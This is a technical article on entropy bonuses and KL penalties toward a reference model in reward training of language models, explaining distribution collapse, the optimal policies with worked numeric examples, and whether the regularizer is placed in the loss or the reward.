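# Entropy bonuses and KL penalties toward a pretrained model

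## Reward training of language models and its two common regularizers

An entropy bonus and a KL penalty are two terms that developers add to the objective when they train a language model to maximise a reward. Reward training alone tends to narrow a model to a few high-scoring outputs, and both terms counteract this. The entropy bonus raises the objective when the model spreads its probability over many outputs. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lowers it when the model departs from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before reward training began. Early papers on training from human preferences described the KL penalty as acting as an entropy bonus, among other functions.

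### From tokens to rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on human judgements, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every one of them, and this list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it, computes the next distribution and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

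$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. For long responses this product becomes tiny, so people add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

Pretraining teaches the model to predict each next token in a large body of text. In reward training, the model produces complete responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written here as π. The reference model is written as π0.

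The score can come from people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked for the better one. From such comparisons (their published dataset has 64,832) they trained a reward model: a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number $r(x,y)$. For a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the training loss is

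$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of two points in score amounts to a prediction that a person will choose the higher-scoring summary 88% of the time. The policy then receives one score per finished summary and nothing along the way.

For mathematics and programming, a simple check can replace the reward model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) describes a minimal version, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one, and no credit for format. Such a reward doesn't require collecting preferences, but it also doesn't measure whether the reasoning leading up to the answer is readable.

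### Why maximising reward alone collapses the policy

It would be natural to blame narrow outputs on a bad reward or a poor search. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that the trouble lies in the objective itself. Plain reward training maximises the expected reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)]$$

which is an average of the rewards of all possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, and it only gets there when all the weight sits on that entry. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. A policy that gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 earns 0.80 on average. A policy that always produces the first earns 1.0, and no other policy does. The second response is nearly as good as the first, and the optimum still gives it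 probability zero. This is distribution collapse.

Neither better exploration nor a better reward solves this problem. Sampling uniformly from every possible sequence during training would only find the same degenerate optimum more reliably. Even if $r$ captured human preferences perfectly over all possible texts, the optimal model would put all its probability on the single best text, and Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody would want a language model that produces only that text.

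When several responses tie for the top score, any division of probability among them is optimal. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a policy that spreads its probability over a thousand correct solutions therefore scores as well as one that repeats a single solution. The objective permits collapse onto one response but does not require it, yet policies collapse anyway. The Alignment Forum version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, reproduces samples from an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which any text containing the word "Paris" earned a reward of 1. Infinitely many sentences qualify, and repeating the word earns nothing more, but the trained model produced text with very little variety that repeated "Paris" as often as possible.

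People disagree about whether collapse onto the truly best response would be a fault. Several readers of the forum version thought it would not. One of them wrote that an optimal action is not random, and that anybody who wants ten different answers should write diversity into the reward instead of asking the model to stay close to web text. Korbak and colleagues had anticipated part of this in a footnote, arguing that even in translation or summarisation, where one good output is enough, a full distribution provides a measure of the model's uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often a poor one. Someone in the forum thread traced the disagreement to whether people want a language model to be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts, and that seems right. The disagreement matters less in practice. One of the objectors granted that collapse onto a *bad* output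 is bad and that early collapse stalls learning, and those are the cases to worry about with the imperfect rewards that developers actually have.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Entropy puts a number on how concentrated a distribution is. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard definitions, which for a policy π and a reference π0 over the same tokens $a$ read:

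$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

$$H(\pi,\pi_0)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi_0(a)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}=H(\pi,\pi_0)-H(\pi)$$

Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence are all averages over tokens the policy generates. Entropy is the average negative log-probability of those tokens under the policy, and cross-entropy is the same average under the reference model. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term that rewards likelihood under the reference model.

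Take the context "She poured the coffee into a" and pretend that the vocabulary has three tokens. The reference model splits its probability almost evenly between "cup" and "mug" and leaves 1% for "the", which would be ungrammatical. Reward training has moved the policy somewhere else. With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats, the contributions are:

| Token | π0 | π | to entropy | to cross-entropy | to KL |
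|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| mug | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Nearly all of the divergence comes from "the", which the policy now produces a fifth of the time and the reference model hardly ever produces. The policy also has higher entropy than the reference model, whose entropy is 0.74. The maximum entropy for three tokens is log 3, about 1.10, which occurs when all three are equally likely.

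KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. In the coffee example, averaging over the reference model's tokens instead of the policy's gives 0.32. Preference training normally averages over the policy's tokens, partly because this makes the divergence convenient to estimate. As Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a program can sample a response from the policy, add up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the response's tokens, and use the difference as an estimate.

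The same formulas apply to whole responses, with a sum over all possible responses in place of the sum over tokens. Token entropy is the entropy of one next-token distribution, and sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses. Training logs usually report some average of token entropy because it takes little compute.

Collapse is visible in such logs. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports training a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, without a KL penalty to translate questions into database queries. The policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within the first 40 steps and stayed low. Accuracy then levelled off, and drawing several answers per question produced fewer and fewer extra successes. In a second run, a small KL penalty early in training slowed the fall in entropy, and accuracy kept improving well past the point where the first run had stalled. This is only one model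 on one task, but the first run shows the stalled learning that the forum objector had in mind.

### Diversity, fluency and naturalness

"Collapse" refers to two distinct problems, outputs that are all alike and outputs that read badly. Korbak and colleagues name perplexity, entropy and the frequency of repetitions as ways to measure the damage, but these do not all measure the same thing.

The diversity of a set of responses to the same prompt is how much they differ from one another. The crudest way to measure it is to sample, say, a hundred responses and count the distinct ones, or the distinct short word sequences in them. But this counts a light paraphrase as a new answer. Embedding distance avoids this problem by using a separate model to turn each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and averaging the distances between the vectors. Entropy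 is a convenient but loose proxy for diversity, and Taricco warns that high token entropy in a language model need not mean useful exploration.

A fluent text is well formed, and a natural one is typical of what people write. The usual approximation to naturalness is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model gives to the text. A perplexity of 4 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a uniform choice among four tokens. In the coffee example, the reference model's perplexity is 4.4 on the policy's tokens and 2.1 on its own. Lower perplexity is not always better. Stiennon and colleagues note that beam search, which looks for high-probability text, can produce repetition, so evaluators count repeated phrases separately.

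The alternative is to have people or a language model judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate the coherence of summaries on a seven-point scale, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses a language model to compare the outputs of two training methods and reports how often each wins. Judges have flaws too. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labellers preferred one model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but in most cases the model had copied whole sentences from the post. The researchers suspected that labellers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

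A text can have one of these properties and lack another. A policy that answers every request for a poem with the same competent sonnet is fluent but not diverse. A response that switches from English to Chinese halfway through may be grammatical in both halves and still be unlike anything a person would write. Lambert lists such language switching among the symptoms of over-optimization. One of the human-written reference summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' data reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic", which is typical enough of a joking forum post but is not well formed.

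An entropy bonus can make a policy's outputs more diverse without making them fluent. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-2 to continue passages from novels, with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward and no KL penalty. Without an entropy bonus, the policy answered every prompt shown with the same string of gibberish, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". With a bonus that targeted an entropy of 30 nats per continuation, the strings varied but were still gibberish. Continuations were 24 tokens long, so 30 nats is roughly equivalent to an even choice among three or four tokens at every step. Both policies averaged about +8.0 on the classifier, equivalent to 99.97% confidence that the text was positive.

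### Two traditions

The two terms came from different problems. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer drivers' preferences from records of their routes. Many patterns of behaviour fit the same records, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds no assumptions beyond the data. They used entropy to resolve this ambiguity, not to keep a learner from narrowing its range of behaviour.

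Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in the direction of higher reward, put the quantity to that second use. They add a bonus to the reward at each step, so that the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, γ a discount on later rewards and α the weight on entropy. The bonus keeps the policy trying actions that it might otherwise abandon too soon; *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, still traces the practice to the original PPO paper of 2017. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control, went further and built the entropy term into its estimates of how valuable each action is. In these settings the choice is small. A driver at a junction has a few roads to pick from, and a robot controller sets a modest number of continuous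 values, whereas a language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point.

KL penalties come from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor*. They pretrained a network on melodies, froze a copy, and rewarded a second network for obeying rules of music theory while penalising it for diverging from the copy. The rules did not fully describe good music, and the frozen copy preserved what the network had learned from real tunes. *Sequence Tutor* also connects the two traditions by noting that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is KL-control with a flat prior, one that favours no action over any other. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chat models with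 a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*.

That same year, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to large pretrained models, subtracting $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$ from the reward of each response, with β as the weight. They used it as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In their story-continuation tasks, it was also part of the task definition, since they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

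Stiennon and colleagues used the same term in 2020 for two purposes. The first was to act as an entropy bonus, so that the policy would keep exploring and not collapse to a single mode. The second was to keep the policy's outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on, because a reward model's scores mean little on text unlike its training data. They did not list coherence, which Ziegler and colleagues had given as a separate purpose. Lambert describes a KL penalty toward a reference model as the regularizer in most preference-training implementations as of 2026, although some developers who train on checkable answers have dropped it.

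## What a KL penalty contains that an entropy bonus lacks

To call the KL penalty an entropy bonus, as Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues did, is accurate for only one of its two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_0(y)-\log\pi(y)\big]=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_0(y)\big]$$

A KL penalty of weight β contains an entropy bonus of the same weight. The rest of the penalty is the likelihood term, the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's outputs. This term is never positive, and it falls as the outputs become less probable under the reference model.

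*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which uses a teacher model as the reference, proves the identity for next-token distributions. It interprets one part of the penalty as making the student's tokens more consistent with the teacher and the other as a local entropy bonus. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) split the penalty the same way for whole responses and give the two parts separate weights.

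Without a reward, the two parts of the KL penalty are highest under different policies. In the coffee example, entropy alone is highest when all three tokens are equally likely. The likelihood term alone is highest when the policy always writes "cup", because the reference model gives it 50% and "mug" only 49%. Their equally weighted sum is highest when the policy reproduces the reference model's 50%, 49% and 1%. Together, the two parts therefore push the policy toward the reference model's proportions rather than toward its most probable text.

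### An entropy bonus is a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution

Suppose that there are N possible responses, and let the reference be the uniform distribution, which gives each of them probability 1/N. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{1/N}=\log N-H(\pi)$$

and so

$$H(\pi)=\log N-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

Since log N doesn't depend on the policy, maximising entropy is the same as staying close to the uniform distribution. An entropy bonus therefore has a reference model too, one that picks each token uniformly at random. For Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations and vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, log N is about 260 nats. Their entropy target of 30 nats left the policy about 230 nats from uniform, which doesn't guarantee that its output was close to English.

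Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use a KL penalty throughout because it is more general, and set the reference to uniform when they want an entropy bonus. In an Atari game, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward uniform play differ at every step by a constant, the logarithm of the number of actions, so the bonus gives the agent a little extra reward for each step the game lasts. In their tests of a Q-learning agent, with only two runs per game, the version with the entropy bonus seemed slightly better than the standard algorithm and the version with the KL penalty did worse. They suspected that the benefit came from the constant. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the constant would be log 50,257, or about 10.8 nats per token, so an entropy bonus summed over a response also rewards length unless the length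 is fixed.

### The two optimal policies

How a regularizer shapes a policy is easiest to see from the policy that maximises the whole objective, reward included. For the KL penalty this is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,\exp(r(y')/\beta)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log π0(y) + β log Z. Put this into the objective and the π0 terms cancel:

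$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π\*. Schulman and colleagues give essentially this argument.

The same result covers the entropy bonus. With a uniform reference, π0(y) is the same number for every response, Z absorbs it, and the optimum is

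$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\exp(r(y)/\alpha)}{Z}$$

with Z now the sum of exp(r/α) over all responses. Two responses with equal rewards are equally probable under this policy, even if one is a sentence and the other is noise. Under the KL penalty, their probabilities stay in the ratio that they had under the reference model.

Korbak and colleagues read the KL formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which gives the probability of each response before accounting for the reward. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Reading exp(r/β) as a probability requires rewards that are never positive,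 but subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the interpretation works for any reward with an upper limit.

On this reading, training fits the policy to a posterior, because maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π\*). Statisticians call this variational inference. The entropy bonus has the same interpretation with a flat prior, under which every string of tokens is equally likely before accounting for the reward. The Bayesian view describes the policy that training aims for better than it describes how training gets there. Korbak and colleagues concede that it doesn't explain why expected reward rose roughly as the square root of the divergence in one set of experiments, and that it offers little help with choosing β.

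### A million strings

Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, and only 100 are fluent. The reference model splits 99% of its probability evenly among the fluent responses and the remaining 1% evenly among the other 999,900. A tenth of each group gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the reward carries no information about fluency. With α and β both set to 0.2, a rewarded response gains a factor of exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), about 148, over an unrewarded one.

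| Strings | Number | Reference model | Optimum with entropy bonus | Optimum with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, reward 1 | 10 | 9.9% | 0.009% | 93.3% |
| Fluent, reward 0 | 90 | 89.1% | 0.001% | 5.7% |
| Other, reward 1 | 99,990 | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| Other, reward 0 | 899,910 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 0.06% |

Under the entropy bonus, each rewarded string has a weight of 148 and every other string has a weight of 1. The 100,000 rewarded strings have a total weight of about 14.8 million, against 0.9 million for the rest, so the expected reward is 14.8/15.7, or 0.94. Under the KL penalty, the rewarded strings start with 10% of the probability. Multiplying their weight by 148 raises their odds from 1 to 9 to about 16.5 to 1. The expected reward is again 0.94, so it can't be used to tell the two policies apart.

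The share of fluent strings is 0.01% under the entropy bonus and 99% under the KL penalty. These match the shares in the uniform distribution and the reference model respectively, because the reward favours fluent and other strings equally. Changing α does not raise the share under the entropy bonus. A larger α moves the policy towards uniform over all million strings and a smaller one towards uniform over the rewarded 100,000, and one string in 10,000 is fluent in both sets.

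Entropy ranks the policies in the opposite order. It is about 11.9 nats under the entropy bonus, close to the maximum of 13.8, and 2.8 nats under the KL penalty, compared with 4.8 for the reference model. Judged by entropy alone, the policy that produces almost nothing but gibberish looks better, and the KL-penalised policy looks partly collapsed. That policy has in fact narrowed, mostly to the ten fluent strings that earn the reward.

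Filtering a model's samples can also produce the same policies without any training. Korbak and colleagues point out that it is another way to approximate such a posterior. If we draw strings from the reference model, keep every rewarded one, and keep each unrewarded one with probability exp(−5), about 0.7%, the strings we keep follow the KL optimum exactly. This takes about nine draws for each string kept. If we draw from the uniform distribution instead, the same filter produces the optimum of the entropy bonus. It rejects the same fraction of strings, but only one in 10,000 of those it keeps is fluent.

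The example makes its conclusion easier to reach by assuming that reward is independent of fluency. A reward that favoured fluent strings would raise their share under either regularizer. But the assumption is plausible when the reward is a narrow classifier or a check on a final answer. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment runs, which produced varied gibberish with near-perfect scores, look much like the entropy column.

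### Neither term, one of them, or both

A KL penalty is the sum of an entropy term and a likelihood term, so a developer could in principle use either, both or neither.

| Terms added to the reward | Optimal policy | In the million-string example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Any distribution over the top-scoring responses, including a single one | Reward 1; any mixture of the 100,000 rewarded strings |
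| Entropy only | exp(r/α)/Z: varied but not fluent | Reward 0.94; 0.01% fluent; 11.9 nats |
| Likelihood only | The one response with the highest r + β log π0 | Reward 1; one of ten fluent strings that tie |
| Both, as in a KL penalty | π0·exp(r/β)/Z: varied and fluent | Reward 0.94; 99% fluent; 2.8 nats |

The likelihood term is no substitute for the whole KL penalty, because without entropy the policy collapses onto a single response. The objective is then an average of r + β log π0, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and it is maximized by putting all the probability on the response with the largest value. Which response that is can depend on β. Suppose one response has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −20 under the reference model, and another has 0.8 and −10. At β = 0.05 the totals are 0.0 and 0.3, so the policy always gives the second response. At β = 0.01 they are 0.8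 and 0.7, so it always gives the first.

In the million-string example, the likelihood term alone does better than the full KL penalty on both reward and fluency, with a reward of 1 and 100% fluency. The ten fluent, rewarded strings tie only because the example gives them equal probabilities. A real model would rarely do so, and the policy would then almost always produce a single string. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether one good response is enough, a question that divided readers of Korbak and colleagues' forum post. According to work they cite, procedures that draw on the whole distribution do considerably better in question answering and translation than the single most probable output.

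### Moving the reference model into the reward

In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) describes an agent that chooses actions by assuming they are optimal and inferring what they must be. He gives the agent a uniform prior over actions and says this loses no generality, because any other prior can be included in the reward. By that argument, every KL penalty is an entropy bonus with a different reward, and the distinction between them is only a matter of notation.

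The algebra bears him out. Define a new reward

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)+\beta\log\pi_0(y)$$

and train on it with an entropy bonus of weight β. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r̃/β), which equals π0·exp(r/β), exactly the optimum under the KL penalty.

Computing r̃ requires log π0, however, so the reference model is still needed. Every sampled response has to be passed through it to obtain the log-probabilities, as in the usual implementation of the penalty that Lambert describes. In the million-string example, β log π0 is −0.92 for a fluent string and −3.68 for any other. The new reward therefore includes a fluency bonus of 2.76 points, while the task reward ranges only from 0 to 1. To get 99% fluent output from an entropy bonus without a reference model, a developer would need another source for those 2.76 points. With a fluency bonus of 1.84 points, only half of the output would be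 fluent.

Levine's remark is right about what the formalism can express, but a developer usually starts with a particular reward and needs to know what to add to it. A reference model is one option. A reward model that penalized gibberish heavily enough would partly replace it, but then the reward model would contain the information about fluency.

The whole KL penalty, including its entropy term, can also go into the reward. Korbak and colleagues write the resulting reward as r + β(log π0 − log π) and show that maximising it is ordinary reinforcement learning in form. They think this redescription explains nothing, because the theory of reinforcement learning gives no reason to choose that reward. They observe that reward maximisation degenerates without divergence minimisation. Divergence minimisation can work on its own, as in generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence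 that averages over the target distribution instead of the policy. This supports their claim that the divergence explains why KL-penalised training succeeds, and it fits the million-string example, where reward alone does not promote fluency.

### Loss term or reward term

So far, entropy has meant the entropy of whole responses. Training code works on tokens, and the connection is the chain rule:

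$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The entropy of a response is the expected sum of its next-token entropies. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes this sum from the average token entropy it logs, and warns that neither measures whether the likely responses are correct.

The distribution over each token affects the sum of per-token entropies in two ways. It adds its own entropy, and it determines how often each later distribution is reached. Suppose that a response has two tokens and the first is A or B. Only one token can follow A, while four can follow B, and the policy chooses evenly among those four. All five responses earn the same reward. If the policy chooses A and B equally often, the first distribution has the highest possible entropy, 0.69 nats, and the whole response has an entropy of 1.39 nats. If it chooses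 B 80% of the time, the entropy of the first distribution falls to 0.50 nats, but all five responses become equally probable and the total rises to log 5, about 1.61 nats.

An entropy bonus in the loss usually increases the entropy of each next-token distribution along a sampled response directly, treating the text so far as given. In the two-token example, the first token's probabilities settle at 50:50 because its update doesn't account for the further choice available after B.

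The alternative is to add −α log π to the reward of each sampled token. Reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so the credit for token t becomes

$$r(y)-\alpha\sum_{s\ge t}\log\pi(y_s\mid x,\,y_{<s})$$

and B earns credit for the variety that comes after it. Levine derives this rule from the response-level objective, and in his solution each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, later entropy included. With α = 1, A has a value of 0 and B has a value of log 4, which gives the 1:4 split that maximises the total. Schulman and colleagues liken the regularizer to a cost for mental effort, of which the loss version counts only the effort of the present moment.

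The practical importance of this difference is less clear. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions on Atari games, training each for 320 million frames. The version with entropy in the reward did as well as the one with entropy in the loss, or possibly better, even though they had tuned the settings only for the loss version, which made the comparison somewhat unfair. For text, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to care about later entropy. They want to lower the entropy of generated text, which tends to drift upward as the text gets longer, but the usual per-token fixes also reduce diversity. They prove that a procedure can avoid this trade-off by adjusting each candidate token according to the expected entropy of its continuations. The procedure needs a model that predicts future entropy, and they consider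 it impractical.

The KL penalty can likewise be applied at the response level or the token level. In the formulas in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the response-level penalty weights each token by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones, while a token-level loss uses only the token's own log-ratio. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the result of the token-level loss a partial derivative at best. The token-level loss omits most of the penalty for a word that is ordinary in itself but leads into text the reference model would hardly ever write.

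An implementation can also lose the reference model by accident, if it takes the usual estimate of the divergence, log π − log π0 on the sampled tokens, as a loss and differentiates it. The reference model is frozen, so the derivative of log π0 is zero, and the derivative of log π averages out to zero over the policy's own samples. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) uses this case to show that a good estimate of a quantity can be a useless loss. The same estimate works as intended in the reward, where the program uses it only to score the sampled tokens and doesn't differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tried both on mathematics problems with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training was stable with the estimate in the reward and became unstable at several settings of β with the estimate in the loss.

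GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, uses another estimate in its loss, π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π). This one does regularize, and it was stable in Shah and colleagues' runs. But Tang and Munos show that for a single choice its gradient is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π0‖π). The reversed divergence averages over the reference model's outputs, so it doesn't contain the policy's entropy. Its optimal policy is β·π0/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If each of the million strings counts as a single choice, this policy has an expected reward of 0.82 instead of 0.94, and 99% of its output is fluent. The two penalties are nearly equal close to the reference model, so Liu and colleagues describe GRPO's version as a first-order approximation.

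These details complicate comparisons between the two regularizers, because PPO implementations typically put the KL penalty in the reward, while policy-gradient code often puts the entropy bonus in the loss. A developer who replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus in the usual way removes the likelihood term and also stops the regularizer from accounting for how each token affects the rest of the response.

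## Why naturalness needs information that entropy does not carry

Suppose a policy writes "The dog slept by the fire" in 2% of its responses and "Fire the by slept dog the" in one in a million. If we swap the two probabilities, the scrambled sentence becomes the common one, but the policy's entropy stays the same. Entropy is the sum of −π log π over all strings, so it doesn't depend on which string has which probability. Any other reshuffling of the probabilities among the strings also leaves it unchanged.

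The KL divergence to a fixed reference model does change. Exchanging the probabilities of strings a and b raises it by

$$\big(\pi(a)-\pi(b)\big)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}$$

which is positive when the exchange moves probability from the string that is likelier under the reference model to the one that is less likely. In the coffee example, the policy wrote "cup" 60% of the time and the ungrammatical "the" 20% of the time. After an exchange of those two numbers, the entropy is still 0.95 nats, but the divergence has gone from 0.53 to 2.09.

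This symmetry explains why the optimal policy under an entropy bonus gives equally rewarded strings the same probability. Swapping the probabilities of two such strings changes neither the expected reward nor the entropy bonus. If the probabilities differed, the swap would produce a second optimal policy, but the objective has only one.

Token entropy has the same limitation. Consider a policy that writes English in a simple cipher, with every token in the vocabulary replaced by another according to a fixed table. It has the same entropy as a policy that writes plain English, both over whole responses and at every step, so their entropy curves in a training log would be the same.

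Entropy does carry some information about text quality. According to Cao and colleagues, a model's output looks incoherent when its entropy is well above the model's average loss on human text, and repetitive when it is well below. A developer could therefore aim for the entropy of natural text instead of maximizing entropy. But enciphered English would meet that target too, and Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment policy still produced gibberish with an entropy target in place.

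### What the uniform distribution is uniform over

Maximising entropy means staying close to the uniform distribution, so the result depends on which strings are possible. For a language model, that depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the vocabulary has only the tokens "a" and "b", and responses are one or two tokens long, there are six possible responses, and a uniform distribution gives "ab" and "ba" a probability of one sixth each. Adding "ab" as a third token raises the number of possible token sequences to twelve. Two of them spell "ab" and one spells "ba", so "ab" is now twice as probable as "ba". Texts of three and four letters also become possible, even though nothing about the language has changed.

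The maximum length matters even more. *SCOPE-RL* (2025), which proposes a way to control entropy during training, defines entropy over responses of at most L tokens and pads shorter ones to L. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many 100-token responses as 99-token ones. If the limit is 100 tokens, all but about one in 50,000 responses drawn from the uniform distribution are 100 tokens long. Raising the limit to 101 makes 100-token responses rare, even though the task is the same.

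Without a length limit, there is no uniform distribution over responses. There are infinitely many finite strings, and if each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. Entropy then has no maximum, since a policy can always increase it by spreading probability over more and longer strings. Picking every token uniformly, with an end marker among the options, produces a proper distribution, with responses averaging about 50,000 tokens. But it isn't uniform over responses, because any particular one-token response is 50,000 times as probable as a particular two-token response.

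With an entropy bonus over strings of unlimited length, an optimal policy therefore exists only if the reward falls fast enough as strings get longer. The optimum is exp(r/α)/Z, which requires Z, the sum of exp(r/α) over all strings, to be finite. The number of strings grows by a factor of 50,000 with each extra token, so the reward has to fall by more than α log 50,000, or about 10.8α, per token, which a reward between 0 and 1 cannot keep doing.

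A KL penalty avoids this problem if the reference model gives all its probability to finite strings. If the reward also has an upper limit, the KL optimum exists without a maximum length. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that many popular families of language models give all their probability to finite strings. In what they call pathological cases, some probability leaks onto sequences that never end.

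### Jaynes and relative entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, dealt with a similar problem for continuous quantities. Suppose we know only that a square has a side between 0 and 1 metre. If we spread our probability evenly over the side, there is a 50% chance that the side is under half a metre. If we spread it evenly over the area instead, the chance is 25%. Both distributions are uniform, and both maximise the usual formula −∫p log p, each in its own variable. Jaynes replaced that formula with

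$$H_c=-\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

where m(x) is a reference measure that transforms along with p when the variable changes. He derived it as the limit of ever finer sets of discrete points, with m as their density. If m is a probability distribution, H_c is just the negative of the KL divergence from p to m.

The formula doesn't determine m. Jaynes acknowledged that the conclusions depend on the choice of m, which he identified with the distribution that describes complete ignorance. To find it, he looked for changes that leave a problem equivalent, such as measuring in different units. Treating any two strings as interchangeable amounts to complete ignorance of the language.

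Text is discrete, however, and for discrete problems Jaynes was satisfied with ordinary entropy. He even thought that maximising it might prove to be the final solution to choosing discrete priors. This does not by itself support the entropy bonus, because his principle maximises entropy subject to everything already known, and we know a great deal about text. In one of his examples, fixing the frequencies of single letters and letter pairs makes the maximum-entropy distribution over long messages a Markov chain, in which each letter depends on the one before. Fixing the frequencies of triples makes each letter depend on the previous two. One could build a language model this way, by maximising entropy under constraints that supply the knowledge of language.

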